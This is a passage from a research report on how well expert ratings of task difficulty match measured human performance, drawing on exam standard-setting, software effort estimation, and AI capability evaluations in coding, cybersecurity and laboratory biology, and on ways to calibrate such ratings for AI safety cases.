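2. Working alone, the judge estimates how many of the 100 would answer each question correctly.
3. The judge converts these estimates to proportions and adds them up, which gives the score a borderline candidate should get.
4. The organisers average the judges' totals to get the pass mark.

Suppose a test has five questions. One judge estimates that 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30% of borderline candidates would answer them correctly, which adds up to 3.0 marks. A second judge's estimates are 80%, 60%, 60%, 40% and 20%, or 2.6 marks. The average is 2.8, which rounds to a pass mark of 3 out of 5.

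Each estimate is an expert rating of difficulty. The corresponding measurement is the question's facility, which is the share of candidates who answer it correctly or, for a question worth several marks, the average mark as a percentage of the maximum. Judges have to predict how people at one skill level will do. Experts must make the same kind of prediction when a safety case defines its attackers as non-experts or apprentices.

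### How accurate judges are without data

*Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) tested judges who knew the candidates personally. Twenty-six teachers predicted how their own sixth-grade pupils, 724 in total, would do on a 50-question science test from their school district. They predicted the results of the whole group better than those of the borderline pupils, but neither prediction was very accurate. According to Peabody, the teachers typically expected borderline pupils to do worse than they did, especially on hard questions, whereas the curse of knowledge would lead teachers to expect them to do better.

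Other studies found smaller errors. Ricker cites a 1999 study by Laura Goodwin in which judges' estimates for borderline candidates differed from the actual results by three percentage points on average. But large errors in opposite directions can average out to a small difference. Impara and Plake later got a result similar to Goodwin's and suggested that the teachers in their earlier study had lacked training and practice.

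Judges are usually better at ranking questions than at predicting exact percentages. Brandon's 2004 research review concluded that judges' estimates rank questions reasonably well but probably stray too often from the actual values. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, took a correlation of 0.6 between estimated and actual difficulty as representative of published studies and simulated its effect on a 60-mark test. The judges' pass mark was within one mark of the correct one about half the time and wrong by three or more marks about a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that judges had no overall bias, so real panels could do worse.

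Teachers' judgments of their pupils correlate with test results to a similar degree. Hoge and Coladarci (1989) reviewed studies of this and found a median correlation of 0.66, with some teachers much more accurate than others. *Judging students' self-concepts* (Praetorius, 2015) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller found a mean of 0.63 across 75 studies. These studies measure how well teachers judge pupils' achievement, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of tasks. The conditions were also favourable, since teachers watch the same pupils for months. Teachers were much worse at judging what they could not easily see. In one study, their judgments of pupils' anxiety about achievement correlated at only 0.21 with the pupils' own reports.

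### Why a high correlation can mislead

Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, compared judged difficulty with actual difficulty on six GCSE mathematics papers, each taken by more than 5,000 candidates. Pupils in England take GCSEs at about 16. The judges compared questions in pairs instead of estimating percentages, and a statistical model turned their choices into a difficulty score for each question. These scores' correlations with facility ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

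Benton compared the panel's judgments with difficulty estimates based on the marks of single candidates picked at random. For most papers, one candidate's marks predicted the questions' facilities about as well as the panel's judgments did. The marks of five candidates almost always predicted them better than the panel did.

Benton also argues that correlations are a poor way to compare studies, because they rise when the questions vary more in difficulty. If an examiner added a few questions such as 3 + 4 to a GCSE paper, every judge would rate them easiest and the correlation would go up, although the judges would be no better at rating the other questions. He prefers to calculate the typical error that remains when someone uses the judgments to predict facility. For *n* questions, it is

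typical error = SD × √((1 − *r*²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2)),

where SD is the standard deviation of the facilities and *r* is the correlation. If *n* is large, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the error by only 20% compared with guessing that every question is average. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. Benton applied the formula to earlier studies, including these:

| Test | Correlation | Spread of facilities (SD, percentage points) | Typical error (percentage points) |
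|---|---|---|---|
| School admissions, arithmetic (1952) | 0.84 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Reading, first year of secondary school (2014) | 0.80 | 25.3 | 15.4 |
| SAT mathematics (2014) | 0.80 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| GCSE biology (2017) | 0.50 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| Road haulage and passenger transport (2009) | 0.18 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The SAT researchers concluded that judges could tell easy questions from hard ones quite well, while the transport-test researchers wondered why their judges had failed. Yet the typical error was smaller on the transport test, because its questions varied less in difficulty. The formula assumes that someone has already used real results to correct the ratings for any constant bias, so uncorrected ratings would have larger errors.

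Tasks for testing AI vary far more in length than exam questions, from seconds of work to days, so even inaccurate ratings can correlate highly with measured times. If raters are typically wrong by a factor of three, and two-thirds of the tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median task's length, the correlation between the logarithms of rated and actual times is about 0.67. It rises to about 0.92 if two-thirds of the tasks take between one-twelfth and 12 times the median. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, so a difficulty margin based on two of their ratings would be just as unreliable in the second.

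Errors in rating single questions also only partly cancel out when questions are combined. Benton randomly split one GCSE paper into two halves worth 50 marks each, and repeated this 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half that judges considered harder was the easier one. This was a favourable case, because he had chosen the paper with the most questions and the joint highest correlation. Two sets of proxy tasks with the same average rating could therefore differ noticeably in difficulty.

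### Estimates pulled toward the middle

Judges often rate easy questions as harder than they are and hard questions as easier. Bramley cites evidence of this from 1953 and 2014, and *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) describes it as common. Impara and Plake's teachers were an exception because they rated hard questions as harder than they were. Peabody reports that later researchers found evidence for the usual pattern and suggested that the studies disagree because they define borderline candidates differently.

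Some of this pull toward the average is a sensible response to uncertainty. A judge who can barely tell which of two questions is harder should rate both near the average, because extreme guesses would be further off. Such ratings can be reasonable predictions and still understate how much tasks differ in difficulty.

The effect on an inability claim depends on who rates the proxy and who rates the threat step. Suppose raters pull every time toward 60 minutes, so that a task four times that long seems only twice as long, and a task 16 times that long seems four times as long. They would rate a 15-minute proxy at 30 minutes and a 16-hour threat step at four hours. The rated difficulty margin would be 8 and the true margin 64, so the error is on the safe side. But suppose these raters put a four-hour proxy at two hours, and someone else correctly estimates the threat step at eight hours. The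 rated margin is then 4 and the true margin is 2. Developers are likely to face the second case more often as models improve, because the models will fail only hard proxies.

Experts underrated a hard problem at the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest sets three problems on each of two days, usually from easiest to hardest, so a problem's position is a rough expert rating. The second problem that year, about a line that turns around a set of points like a windmill, was in a position meant for medium difficulty, but fewer than one in twenty contestants got full marks. It requires no advanced mathematics and has a short solution once the solver finds the right idea. The curse of knowledge should be strongest for problems of this kind.

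### What judges do with real data

Many exam boards let judges revise their estimates after a discussion, after seeing how real candidates did, or both. Novaković (2008) separated the two effects in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*. Seven judges rated two anatomy and physiology tests for fitness instructors, with 27 and 28 questions. They discussed both tests before revising their estimates, but saw candidates' results only for the second. From earlier data on the questions, Novaković calculated that the correct pass mark for each test was 18.

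| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation before the meeting | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation after the meeting | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Average number of estimates each judge changed | 5 | 11 |
| Judges' pass mark, before and after | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |

The data improved the judges' ranking but barely reduced their bias. They still expected too much of borderline candidates, although they had seen that candidates as a whole averaged only 16 marks on the second test. Such correlations are also unstable. The same people rated similar questions on both tests, yet one starting correlation was far higher than the other. With fewer than 30 questions per test, a gap that large could be due to chance.

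Peabody describes two studies of medical exams in which judges' estimates became more alike after discussion but came no closer to the questions' actual difficulty until the judges saw data. In a third study, judges in separate groups agreed more with one another than with the candidates' results, which suggests that they shared mistaken ideas about what is hard. Irregular's practice of having staff review one another's SOLVE scores could likewise make the scores more consistent without making them more accurate.

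The improvement after judges see data is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because judges may simply copy the figures. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, tested this by showing judges for a medical licensing exam true results for some questions and altered results for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. In a follow-up that Peabody describes, the researchers warned judges that some of the data was false. The judges then relied on the data less, but still changed their estimates about as much for false figures as for true ones.

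In his own study, Peabody got different results from doctors who answered each exam question and then rated it online, without discussion. Those who had answered a question correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty over the data. In a study of 45 questions, Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) found that judges expected fewer borderline candidates to succeed on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. Both findings suggest that experts partly use their own success as a measure of difficulty.

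Judges' first estimates can be wrong enough to affect who passes. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, analysed 18 panels for three medical licensing exams. Every panel's pass mark changed significantly after the judges saw examinee performance data, and for most panels the change noticeably altered how many candidates would fail.

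### Estimates of working time

Exam judges estimate what share of people will succeed, while raters of AI tasks often estimate how many hours a task will take. Psychologists study these time estimates as predictions of task duration, and engineers study them as effort estimation. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews both fields together.

The best-known error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have overrun. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average but took about 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

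Overruns in software are usually smaller. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found that projects typically took 30–40% more effort than estimated, though abandoned projects have no final figure to compare with the estimate. An error of that size would barely affect a difficulty margin of 5. But software teams estimate their own work, often on systems they know, and can drop features if they fall behind. Someone who rates a hacking challenge for an imagined stranger has none of these advantages, so the error could be much larger.

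Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. A rater who estimates how long a task would take them is therefore more likely to underestimate than one who estimates how long it would take someone else. If one expert rates the proxy the first way and another rates the threat step the second way, the difficulty margin will look too large.

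The wording of the question also affects estimates. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work would take, and others how much of it they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question led to much lower estimates for the same work. They think this is a form of anchoring, in which a number people just saw pulls their estimate toward it. A safety team could easily mix the two questions, for example by asking how long a proxy takes and then what an attacker could achieve in a week.

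Formal models do not reliably estimate software effort more accurately than experts do. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports that expert judgment is the most common way to estimate software projects. His later article, *Practical Guidelines for Expert-Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, counts 15 studies that compared experts with formal models. Experts were more accurate in five, models in five, and the other five found no difference.

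### Applying these results to long tasks

Exam questions are probably easier to rate than long AI tasks. Most exam questions take minutes and have an agreed answer, and judges often teach the kind of people who will attempt them. A security expert, by contrast, may never have watched a beginner try to break into a server. Long tasks also allow more false starts, which a rater who knows the solution may leave out of the estimate.

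Benton's finding about single candidates may partly apply to AI capability tasks. One person's time on a task is a very imprecise measure of its difficulty, but if panels of security experts are no better than panels of exam judges, the times of one suitable person who attempts every task might rank the tasks as well as a panel could. Attempting a set of exam questions takes an hour or two, but attempting 50 tasks of 30 hours each would take 1,500 hours, so this method is mainly useful for shorter tasks.

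England's Standards and Testing Agency tries out its primary-school questions on about 1,000 pupils who have little reason to do their best. For the 2017 mathematics test, Benton also reports a correlation of 0.976 between question difficulty in these trials and in the real exam. Low motivation therefore had almost no effect on which questions were relatively hard, though a correlation cannot show whether it made all of them look harder. The result is relevant to using volunteers in place of real attackers, who may be far more motivated, but motivation probably matters more on a task that takes days, because an unmotivated volunteer can give up. The tasks that need the most persistence would then look harder than they are for a determined attacker.

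## How well do the two match on tasks used to test AI?

Developers of AI tests mostly use expert ratings for tasks that nobody has timed, so they can check very few of those ratings. Exam boards, by contrast, can compare their judges' ratings with the results of thousands of candidates. The existing comparisons for AI tasks come from software, cybersecurity and laboratory biology.

### SWE-bench Verified

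SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of problems from large open-source software projects. Contractors estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They sorted the problems into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

Kwa and colleagues wanted to calculate time horizons from these labels, so they checked the labels against seven baselines on six tasks. The four tasks labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one was within the labelled range. The two labelled "one to four hours" took between two and three hours.

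They converted each label to a single time by taking the geometric mean of its limits. For one to four hours, this gives √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes, and the measured average was 131.6 minutes. For under 15 minutes, they used 3.9 minutes, which implies a lower limit of one minute, but the geometric mean of the measured times was 32.9 minutes. The assumed time was therefore too short by a factor of 8.4 for the short tasks but only 1.1 for the long ones.

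The conversion accounts for some of that error. With a lower limit of five minutes, the figure for the short tasks would have been 8.7 minutes and the error would have been about fourfold. The sample is also tiny. A 95% range calculated from the four short-task times alone runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours, which excludes 3.9 minutes but includes 15.

The contractors' ratings may have been accurate for the engineer they had in mind, since METR's baseliners were new to the code. If a newcomer needs about 29 minutes to learn their way around a project, a 3.9-minute fix takes 33 minutes and a two-hour fix takes 149 minutes, which is roughly what METR measured. The seven baselines cannot show whether the ratings were biased or the baseliners took longer because they didn't know the code.

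### How the labels changed the trend

AI progress looked faster when measured with the labels. Models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error in the short tasks' times may explain the difference.

A weak model succeeds mainly on the shortest tasks, so its horizon depends on their times. If those times are eight times too short, so is the horizon. A stronger model's horizon depends more on longer tasks, whose assumed times were about right. The trend line therefore starts too low and climbs too steeply. The gap between the two sets of horizons does shrink as models improve:

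| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

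By a rough calculation, the error is large enough to explain this. The long tasks are 31 times as long as the short ones by the assumed times, or nearly five doublings, but only four times as long by the measured times, or two doublings. Each doubling in assumed time is therefore about 0.4 of a doubling in measured time, so a doubling time of 70 days becomes about 170. This overshoots the 143 days on METR's own tasks, which could easily happen with only six timed tasks.

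Both long tasks took longer than all four short ones, so the order of the two groups was correct. But the difference between the groups was almost eight times as large in the labels as in the measured times, so a difficulty margin based on the labels would be too large by the same factor.

### Maintainers and contractors

METR also compared the maintainers of one of its own code repositories with outside contractors on real work. It took five recent problems from the repository and split one in two, making six tasks. The maintainers had already solved them, and METR recorded how long that took. It then had contractors attempt some of the tasks, and has contractor times for four.

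The maintainers had needed 5 minutes for three of these tasks and 20 minutes for the fourth. The contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes for the first three, one of which METR had slightly altered, and 113 minutes for the fourth. They took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers, with a geometric mean of about 12. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the 113-minute solution still needed changes. Maintainers graded every solution as if deciding whether to accept it, and they gave this one only 0.25 out of 1.

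Both sets of times are measurements, so this comparison does not test ratings. But maintainers are obvious people to ask how long a task takes, and an estimate based on a maintainer's own experience could be wrong by a factor of 12 for everyone else, even if it is accurate for maintainers.

METR ran three models on the same tasks and found that the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The table below makes a similar comparison for the four tasks that have times from both groups. It uses the models' horizons on METR's main suite and the simplified curve from earlier, in which the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*).

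| Model | Predicted success from maintainers' times | Predicted success from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The scores include partial credit, so they are not quite success rates, but they are much closer to the predictions from contractors' times.

The contractors' times predicted the average much better than they predicted single tasks. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. On another task, which took a contractor 69 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five runs and GPT-4o scored zero in all five.

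People and models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble working within a large body of code. Contractors' times might therefore stop matching how hard the tasks are for models once models improve at one of these skills and not the other.

A smaller experiment by METR shows that a sensible judgment of how hard a task is for people can be wrong for a model. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. As one would expect, people took longer, 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions called the document the "AR report", while the file had a slightly different name. The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing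 and guessed. When the instructions left out that phrase, it searched more broadly.

### Professionals' times in cybersecurity

Sean Peters's work offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in cybersecurity. In 2025, he estimated the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, using first solve times and AI-assisted estimates for most of the longer tasks. Later that year, in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he listed the human time estimates among the study's limitations. He then founded Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the work with ten security professionals.

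According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours. That is 30 times Peters's earlier figure of six minutes, but these models came out eight to ten months after the best models in the first study. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that much progress would raise a six-minute horizon to between 16 and 20 minutes, which still leaves about a tenfold difference.

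First solve times could be too short by a factor of ten, so the professionals' times could account for the whole tenfold difference. But Lyptus also gave each model a budget of two million tokens (the units in which models read and write text), while Peters had allowed only a small number of commands. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with ten million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If a larger budget alone can more than triple a horizon, the new human times may account for only part of the difference.

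Lyptus also found a longer doubling time than Peters, although correcting an underestimate of only the longer tasks should have shortened it. Peters had reported about five months for models from the previous five years, while Lyptus found 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024. Something else must therefore have changed, perhaps the short tasks.

None of these figures isolates the effect of replacing estimates with measured times. To measure that effect, someone would have to calculate the same models' horizons on the same tasks, once with the old estimates and once with the professionals' times.

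Measured times also depend on which professionals are timed. Lyptus's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered people tasks matched to their skills. A specialist working on familiar kinds of flaw will be faster than a general practitioner, so Lyptus's times may still be shorter than many of the attackers described in a safety case would need.

### Contest tasks and less skilled users

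Peters and Lyptus estimated how long experts take, while the research organisation RAND studied less skilled people in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned. RAND gave capture-the-flag challenges to novices and to technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours and could use chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025.

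According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants generally struggled even with AI, which made no statistically significant difference, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. This agrees with RAND's division of the challenges into easier and harder ones, provided RAND made it before seeing the results.

But when almost everyone fails, the results can't show how hard a task is. If none of *n* people solve a challenge, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 people. A challenge that one person in 12 could solve could therefore look the same as one that nobody could solve. The results also couldn't confirm that a harder challenge belonged in a tier for technical users rather than one for experts, because both groups had great difficulty with it.

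Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out work on a computer, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no security knowledge. The models were newer than the participants' chatbots and could act on their own instead of giving advice. Even so, a developer who had accurately measured how hard these challenges were for people would have learned little about how hard they were for the next models.

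### A laboratory trial with novices

The most detailed comparison comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps for building a virus. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked with harmless materials and without instruction from staff, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

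To decide how many people they needed, Hong and colleagues had assumed a success rate for each of the three core tasks. They drew on expert consultation and pilot testing to judge how hard the work would be. These assumptions can be set against the results:

| Task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | 78% | – | 82% |
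| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | – | 7% | – | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

For the internet-only group, the researchers' assumptions were almost exactly right for cell culture but more than three times too high for cloning and virus production. They had also assumed that cloning would be the easiest core task, but cell culture was easiest by far. In the AI group, the actual order was the reverse of the assumed one, though cloning and virus production were only two successes apart.

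Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, which is odd because they had assumed 53%. They seem to be referring to a common belief that the task would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working beside someone experienced. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have partly replaced that kind of learning.

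If a safety case treated this work as the threat step, overestimating novices' success would err on the side of caution. But if experts assumed that novices cannot learn cell culture without a teacher, a developer might rely on a barrier that more than half of novices can pass.

The trial's designers underestimated the difficulty of even its simplest task, micropipetting. So few participants passed at first that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. After the trial, but before they knew which group each result came from, they also lowered the passing standard for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve.

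### What the completion rates measure

The completion rates reflect more than difficulty. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had successfully cultured cells. RNA quantification only became available in the 23rd of the 39 sessions, so its 7% completion rate partly reflects the shorter time. Participants also chose how to divide their time between tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't separate these effects from task difficulty.

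Dropouts affected the results less. The researchers counted the 25 participants who left or missed too many sessions as failures, unless they had already succeeded. Leaving them out raises the internet-only group's success rate on all three core tasks only slightly, from 6.6% to 7.8%.

Ranking tasks by number of attempts would make micropipetting, the task that most people passed, the hardest. Among internet-only participants who succeeded, the median number of attempts was eight for micropipetting but two for each of the three tasks with the lowest success rates. This probably reflects how quickly people could repeat micropipetting, and it leaves out everyone who never succeeded. Completion time can't be used instead, because fewer than half of participants finished cloning, virus production or RNA quantification, so these tasks have no median time.

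The results also show why success rates for single steps can mislead. If success on each core task were independent, the internet-only group's chance of completing all three would be 55% × 18% × 12%, or 1.2%. At that rate, fewer than one of its 76 members would be expected to complete all three, but five did. The requirement to culture cells first explains some of the difference. But even if everyone who produced the virus had cultured cells, independence between the other two tasks would predict fewer than two people. Participants who succeeded at one hard task were much more likely to succeed at another. An expert who multiplies the success rates for each part of an attack would therefore overestimate its difficulty, which is a dangerous error when assessing a threat.

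### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, a separate group of researchers, asked 77 people to estimate what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports the estimates of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

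| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

The internet-only column is the better test of difficulty ratings, because the other also required a guess about how much AI would help. Five of the 76 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14.5% for the true rate. The superforecasters' median and the overall median are both inside this interval, so the typical forecaster may have judged the difficulty about right. The virologists' 30% is far above it, and the 18.8% that Hong and colleagues had assumed is also above it.

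The virologists, who knew the work best, were the worst at predicting how beginners would do. This is consistent with the curse of knowledge, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the virologists and everyone else was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for the internet-only group). Superforecasters are also chosen for their accuracy, so their advantage may come from forecasting skill rather than from knowing less virology. Comparing virologists with intermediate students would test the curse of knowledge better.

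All the medians were too high for the AI group, whose confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. Strong AI results on written tests may have encouraged these high estimates. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a co-author's reflections on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts who saw such scores had reason to expect that a beginner using the same model would do well in a laboratory.

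### How little there is to go on

Across this work, people have compared prior difficulty ratings with human results on about 25 tasks: six from SWE-bench Verified, three from the biology trial, and the 16 hacking challenges in Irregular's test of SOLVE.

The 25 tasks also poorly represent the tasks that matter most. METR timed no SWE-bench task rated above four hours, and Irregular's scores are not in hours. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, and none of these comparisons shows how accurate such estimates are.

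## Can ratings be corrected without timing people on every task?

Testers have too few comparisons between rated and measured difficulty to assume that ratings are accurate, and timing people on every long task could cost millions of dollars. For less money, testers can question raters more carefully, time people on a sample of tasks and use the results to correct the other ratings, ask language models for estimates, or infer difficulty from which tasks models solve.

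### Better questions for raters

A panel is more accurate than one rater only to the extent that the raters' errors differ. Let *b* be the typical error that all raters share and *s* the typical error of each individual, both on a logarithmic scale. The average of *n* ratings then has a typical error of

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

If both errors are a factor of two, one rater is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, four raters by 2.2, and a thousand raters by 2.0. Raters should also give their estimates before talking to one another, because discussion made exam judges' ratings more alike but no more accurate.

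Raters may find it easier to say which of two tasks is harder than to put a number on either. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, argue that comparisons give more accurate estimates than rating questions one at a time, which had mostly produced disappointing results. The mathematics education charity MEI (2021) showed 12 judges pairs of GCSE mathematics questions and had them click on the harder question in each pair. Nearly all the judges were doctoral students in mathematics.

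A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each task. If tasks *i* and *j* have scores *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ, the chance that a rater picks *i* as harder is

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ))).

If three-quarters of raters pick *i* over *j*, *i*'s score is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than *j*'s. The scores have no unit, but testers can convert them to hours if they include anchor tasks, whose times are known. Suppose a one-hour anchor scores 0 and an eight-hour anchor scores 2.1. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so each doubling adds 0.7. An untimed task that scores 1.4 should then take about four hours.

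This conversion works only if scores rise steadily with the logarithm of time. It also requires raters to disagree on some comparisons. If every rater says a day-long task is harder than a five-minute one, the answers don't show how much harder, so the set needs tasks of intermediate length to link the two. Simulations suggest that each task may need about 41 comparisons, or 1,025 in total for 50 tasks. For hacking challenges, raters would also have to understand both solutions before each choice.

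Comparing tasks in pairs removes the effect of a rater who halves every time estimate, but not the effect of a bias that is stronger for some tasks than others. A rater who knows the solutions will still judge a task that depends on a trick to be easier than an equally hard task that takes steady work. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to correct for judges' systematic biases in *GCSE science expected difficulty* (2017). The judges Benton found to be no better than a single candidate's marks had also compared questions in pairs.

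Testers should also describe the imagined solver precisely. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested how much the wording matters when a language model does the rating. Across 1,800 conversations, Claude's time estimates for an "employee with appropriate skills" correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale with its estimates for similar descriptions. These descriptions were near-synonyms, though, and the estimates could correlate this strongly even if one wording led to longer times overall. The solver's familiarity with the system matters far more. METR's contractors took about 12 times as long as the maintainers, so a description that leaves out familiarity could cause an error of that size.

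A good description of the solver would include their training, familiarity with the system, permitted tools (including AI), and time limit. Raters would then estimate the time by which half of such people would finish, so that their estimates account for failures.

Raters can also see the measured times for several tasks before they rate the others. In one of the psychology experiments described earlier, people made more accurate predictions when they knew how long others had taken. The example tasks should include both short and long ones, because a rater who sees only one-hour examples may pull every estimate toward an hour.

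### Timing a sample

Testers who time people on some tasks can use the results to correct the ratings of the rest. In the invented example below, experts rated a large set of tasks, and testers then timed people on five of them.

| Rated time | Measured time | Time predicted by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
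| 2 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Testers take the logarithm of every time and fit a straight line that predicts measured time from rated time. With times in hours and logarithms to base 2, the best line here is

log₂(measured) = 1 + 1.5 × log₂(rated),

or measured = 2 × rated^1.5. The 1 shows that a task rated at one hour typically takes two. The 1.5 shows that the ratings understate differences between tasks, since each doubling of rated time corresponds to 1.5 doublings of measured time. An untimed task rated at three hours has a corrected time of 2 × 3^1.5, or 10.4 hours.

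The correction removes the ratings' average bias but not the errors on individual tasks, which are typically a factor of 1.6 in the example. Five tasks are also too few to estimate the line precisely, so the 95% range for the three-hour task is 1.6 to 68 hours. With a very large sample and the same scatter, the range would still be 4 to 27 hours. Calibration therefore helps more with the average of many tasks than with an inability claim that depends on one or two.

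Leaving long tasks out of the sample saves testers most of the work, but it can make them underestimate how long those tasks take. In the example, with one attempt per task, the two longest tasks account for 24 of the 26 hours of work. A line fitted to only the three shortest tasks would be measured = 1.26 × rated, which predicts about five hours for the task that really takes 16. If a model fails that task and the threat step takes 20 hours, the difficulty margin would appear to be 4 when it is really 1.25.

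Real estimates can go wrong in a similar way. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, a finance professional estimated that tasks would take 8–16 hours, averaging 12.5. Analysts took 6.5–35 hours, averaging more than 18. Multiplying every estimate by 1.44 would correct the average, but the estimates would then range from 11.5 to 23 hours, which is still much too narrow. Some of the extra time went into following detailed grading criteria and preparing presentations, which the professional had not fully allowed for.

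The assumed times in SWE-bench Verified had the opposite error, exaggerating the difference between short and long tasks. Testers therefore can't apply a correction from another project, and should time people on randomly chosen tasks from each band of rated length.

They also need to decide whether to correct the estimate for the threat step, which nobody can time. If raters estimate that every task takes twice as long as it does, correcting only the proxy would leave the threat step's time doubled and make the difficulty margin twice as large as it should be. Applying the same correction to both avoids this if the same people rated them, but the threat step may be much longer than any task in the sample, so the correction may not hold for it.

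### Estimates by language models

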